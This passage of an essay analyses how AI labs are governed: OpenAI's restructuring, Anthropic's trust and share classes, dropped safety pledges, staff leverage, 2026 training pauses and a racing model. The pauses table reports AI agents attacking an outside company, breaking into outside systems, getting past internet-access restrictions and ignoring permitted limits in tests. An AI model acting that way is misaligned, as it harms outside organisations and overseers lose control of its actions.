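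One such failure doesn't show that all guardians fail, and an ice-cream boycott is a poor guide to a decision about a dangerous model. But the comparison does show a real difficulty, because guardians won't protect a mission that costs money if investors can easily dismiss them, yet they may use their power badly for years if nobody can.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26%. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, so outside investors still can't replace the board by buying more shares.

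OpenAI also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have fought the change. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra precautions or halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board.

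On paper this is a stronger safety rule than Anthropic's, since Anthropic's directors have to balance the public benefit against investors' financial interests. Its weakness is that OpenAI initially put nearly the same people on both boards, so a foundation director judging whether the company's board had made a dangerous decision would often have been judging her own vote. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board, which would separate the boards modestly.

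Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a long delay to a product could reduce what it can spend on charity. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee is using its authority unless it publishes its decisions, because a halt it ordered would look much like one that managers chose.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic divides control among several groups by giving them different kinds of shares.

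| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Together, 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
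| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says the aim is to make directors balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit when a decision has consequences far beyond the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe how the trust would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. They worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the design well but are not independent.

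Suppose the trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' Class F share decides who gets the other three. If the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss him themselves. They would have to rely on their four directors to do it, or replace those directors with people who would. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't let them stop this, because Class F has no vote on the trust's seats.

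On most other questions, four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the general vote, so with the Class F share, all seven together have roughly 61%. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they would keep their majority even if they gave away 98% of their shares. If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. This is more likely once a founder has left, because the remaining six could tie.

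The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, while the trust's share has no end date. Once the Class F share lapses, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time, which slows any attempt to take control.

Mowshowitz read the filing and thinks the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it already included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The law paper on Ben & Jerry's calls this a "kill switch". AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

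The new share classes would make Mowshowitz's claim plausible if the limited matters on which employees vote include changes to the trust. The cover of Anthropic's filing doesn't list those matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as "specified protections", which could mean that employees help defend the trust, help override it, or both. Ordinary Delaware law wouldn't let the founders abolish the trust's power with a simple majority, because the board normally has to propose a charter change and a class of shares that would lose power votes on it separately. An override would therefore need a special clause, and Mowshowitz's reading is the main public evidence for one that works through the founders and staff.

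If he is right, neither investors nor founders can any longer remove the trust's powers on their own. That improves on the 2023 design for anyone worried mainly about investors. But OpenAI's board was defeated by a chief executive who had nearly all his staff behind him. Anthropic's founders and employees could also threaten to leave, so the trust might have to give way to them whatever the clauses allow.

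The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including, in April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It hasn't had a public fight with Anthropic's management, so nobody knows how it would behave in one. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. People with their experience may be good at asking whether managers followed a process, but they will depend on Anthropic's researchers to know whether a model is dangerous.

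### Labs that answer to a parent

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have no trust or foundation above them. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years over a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Alphabet's management can change DeepMind's budget, leader and priorities. Management answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the shareholder votes.

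Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares in Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and they give him a majority of the votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. As minority shareholders, the activists could raise the subject but not force a change.

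One person with firm control can also accept a loss that other investors would refuse. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year and no shareholder could outvote him, but for the same reason nobody could force him to delay it. Founder control at Anthropic has a similar strength and weakness, though four people must agree and the trust operates alongside them.

Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want company law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. This would give xAI a check it currently lacks, if the law covered a division of SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such committees, and the difference between them suggests that the law should specify whether a committee can halt a release or only advise, since the power to halt is much stronger.

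### Promises in writing

OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead. It probably came closest to acting on this promise in 2023, when the directors who had removed Altman approached Amodei about a deal that could have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei turned them down, and the promise doesn't specify what OpenAI should do when a rival doesn't want its help.

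Critics can reasonably argue that the conditions have since been met. Anthropic has models as good as OpenAI's and says a great deal about safety, and people at both companies expect extremely capable AI soon. OpenAI could reply that the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so no particular event obliges it to act. It could also reply that the promise applies only if another project gets close to AGI first. According to 72news.ru, a Russian news site, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company had already reached that level, which would make OpenAI the project that others should assist.

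A better argument against keeping the promise as written is that if the two strongest labs joined forces, a single company would have enormous power, which the Charter also warns against. OpenAI could have made that argument openly and proposed a replacement. Instead, it left the promise in an old document and omitted it from newer principles, so it is hard to know whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

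Anthropic's change was more explicit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required safeguards to match its models' abilities, a rule that, in the policy's words, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models got ahead of the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article that quotes this wording, also cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

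In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic also promised more disclosure than before, including regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap for improving its safeguards.

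Critics say Anthropic dropped its pledge just as it began to face the pressure the pledge was meant to resist. Under the new rule, Anthropic is most likely to pause when it is well ahead, which is when pausing would least harm its competitive position. In a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest, the promise may not apply. The company would answer that pausing in a close race hands the lead to someone less careful. That could be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic presented the pledge as a reason to trust it. Employees who joined because of the pledge had no vote on removing it.

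The rule would have lasted longer in the certificate of incorporation, where only a difficult vote could change it. But this might also have preserved bad rules, because nobody knew in 2023 which safety tests would still make sense three years later. A lab could instead commit to a procedure for changing the tests. For example, it could promise that any weakening of its safety policy needs the consent of directors chosen by the trust and takes effect only after six months. The lab would then be less likely to rush the decision in response to a rival's release.

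### What staff can force

Researchers' market value gives them leverage that most employees don't have. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort people have put into it. He thinks this is partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys.

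The 2023 letter at OpenAI was the most powerful use of this leverage so far, and its purpose was to restore a chief executive. Nearly everyone at the company signed it, they had somewhere else to work, and the board could meet their demand in an afternoon. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had more signatories, but they were spread across the leading labs, and they wanted tools for slowing down automated AI development. Those tools would take longer to build, and a manager can agree with the aim for a long time before doing anything expensive.

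The later letter seems to have had some influence. In September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman agreed with its main message. But both companies had serious incidents between the letter and the essay, so it is impossible to say how much the signatories contributed.

By the autumn, Axios was describing something close to a revolt. According to a summary by 72news.ru, any deal the companies make with the Trump administration, with each other or internationally needs the approval of their leading scientists. Researchers had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working more closely with legislators in several states. A source close to the administration complained that researchers had "castrated" the company. The source wanted a more pliable OpenAI and may have exaggerated, but the complaint is useful evidence that the researchers won because it came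 from the losing side.

Employees' leverage is limited and uneven. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers that same autumn because three people are much easier to replace than 745. A lab would also usually pay most to keep the researchers who make its models better, so it may listen to them more closely than to the people who test for danger.

Equity, however, gives employees a financial reason to oppose delays. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares, and a six-month delay would lower the share price by 10%. The delay would cost her $500,000, and if it prevented an accident, nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. She may still support it, but she has a personal reason to find the evidence of danger unconvincing. OpenAI's employees didn't face this conflict in 2023, because Altman's return, which most of them seem to have wanted, also saved their share sale. Toner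 added that many feared retaliation if they didn't back Altman, so the signatures aren't evidence of greed or loyalty alone.

Anthropic's founders have far more at stake. Each kept roughly 240 million shares after the November flotation, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about $4 billion each. The pledge weakens their selfish motive to raise the share price but adds an altruistic one, because a higher price means more money for charity.

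Anthropic's filing warns investors that pursuing the public benefit may lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. The Greek report *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, from Newmoney, notes that the filing also lists competitive pressure among the things that could draw the company away from its mission. Lawyers include every risk they can think of in such documents, but reducing one of these two risks can increase the other.

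### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. The details come mostly from their own announcements and from news agencies that reported them.

| Lab and month | Trigger | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had attacked an outside company during a test | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | Training restarted, and GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September |
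| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests | Outside security tests, and the riskier kinds of training exercise for several weeks | Anthropic announced tighter security and alignment work |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
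| OpenAI, September | In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted limits | The planned October release | OpenAI shelved the model's release |

Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, tied it to a failure on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer. Both could have contributed.

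The companies deserve credit for these decisions. Two weeks is about 4% of a year's training time, and a company that delays can lose first place. OpenAI was also considering a share offering, which gave it a strong reason not to announce that it couldn't control its most advanced systems.

But three of the four pauses followed a failure that had already happened, so they are weak evidence of whether managers would pause because a researcher predicted a failure. The August pauses also left existing products on sale, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing that quarter.

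The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. Even so, safety and business interests partly overlapped. A customer who asks an agent to update one database doesn't want it changing others, so a model that ignores its limits is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. None of the known pauses clearly involved the hardest case, a model that customers loved and only the safety team thought was dangerous.

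By November both companies had let outside evaluators see more of their work, so someone other than the managers could see the results that ought to trigger the next pause. This access may matter more than Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary.

### Why a lab may not stop alone

The usual defence of racing can be set out as a game in which two labs each choose either to race or to hold back and spend extra months on testing and security. The numbers are invented scores that combine each lab's profit with its own view of the danger, and higher is better.

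| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Labs A and B would both rather hold back together, for 3 points each, than race together, for 1 point each. But if B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, even if neither is greedy or careless.

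The result depends on how much a lab values winning alone. Suppose both labs fear an accident enough that racing against a careful rival is worth only 2 points. Each would then hold back if it were sure the other would too. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back, holding back is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points to A, and racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so A holds back. At 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so A races. The two choices are worth the same at 50%.

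So a lab that takes the danger seriously needs fairly good evidence about its rival, though not a guarantee. Outside evaluators can supply some of that evidence. Anthropic's behaviour fits this version of the game reasonably well. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will accept evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

More competitors make restraint harder. If a lab has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 41%. One reckless company might be enough to keep the others racing, even if they would all prefer to stop.

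The first table is too pessimistic about real labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without waiting for everyone else. An accident caused by a lab's own model hurts that lab more than its rivals, so restraint can be in its interest for a few weeks. The argument is better at explaining why the pauses were short and why Anthropic abandoned a promise that might have required a long one.

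A lab also estimates the numbers in its own table, so Zarkesh's worry about Anthropic's distrust of its rivals applies here. A manager who wants to race can always assume that the other side will race, and the calculation will then favor racing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to rivals without it. Anyone who believes that will consider almost any long pause too damaging.

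### Stopping a lab from outside

An agreement between competing labs to delay their products could break antitrust law, so they may need a government to approve a joint slowdown. A government could also order one lab to stop, which raises the question of who should have that power.

Anthropic's answer drew criticism in the autumn of 2026, when a federal bill it had been privately circulating became public. According to Wiblin, the draft would let the federal government halt a training run only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington and showed that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents.

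Wiblin thinks this would usually leave Anthropic to decide for itself when to stop, which is strange for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. He accepts that Anthropic has good reason to fear giving a hostile administration wide discretion, since officials could use a safety power to extract political favours. Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended the draft at length. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better and blamed communication, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. At the time, Wiblin found no sign that the rewrite would let states halt training or deployment themselves.

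He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. A president who wanted to protect a favoured lab then couldn't block every case, and one who wanted to punish an enemy would still have to convince a judge. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have already got OpenAI to accept a committee that can halt its releases. They could do this because a charity had founded the company and the states supervise charities. They have no comparable power over Anthropic, Google or Meta.
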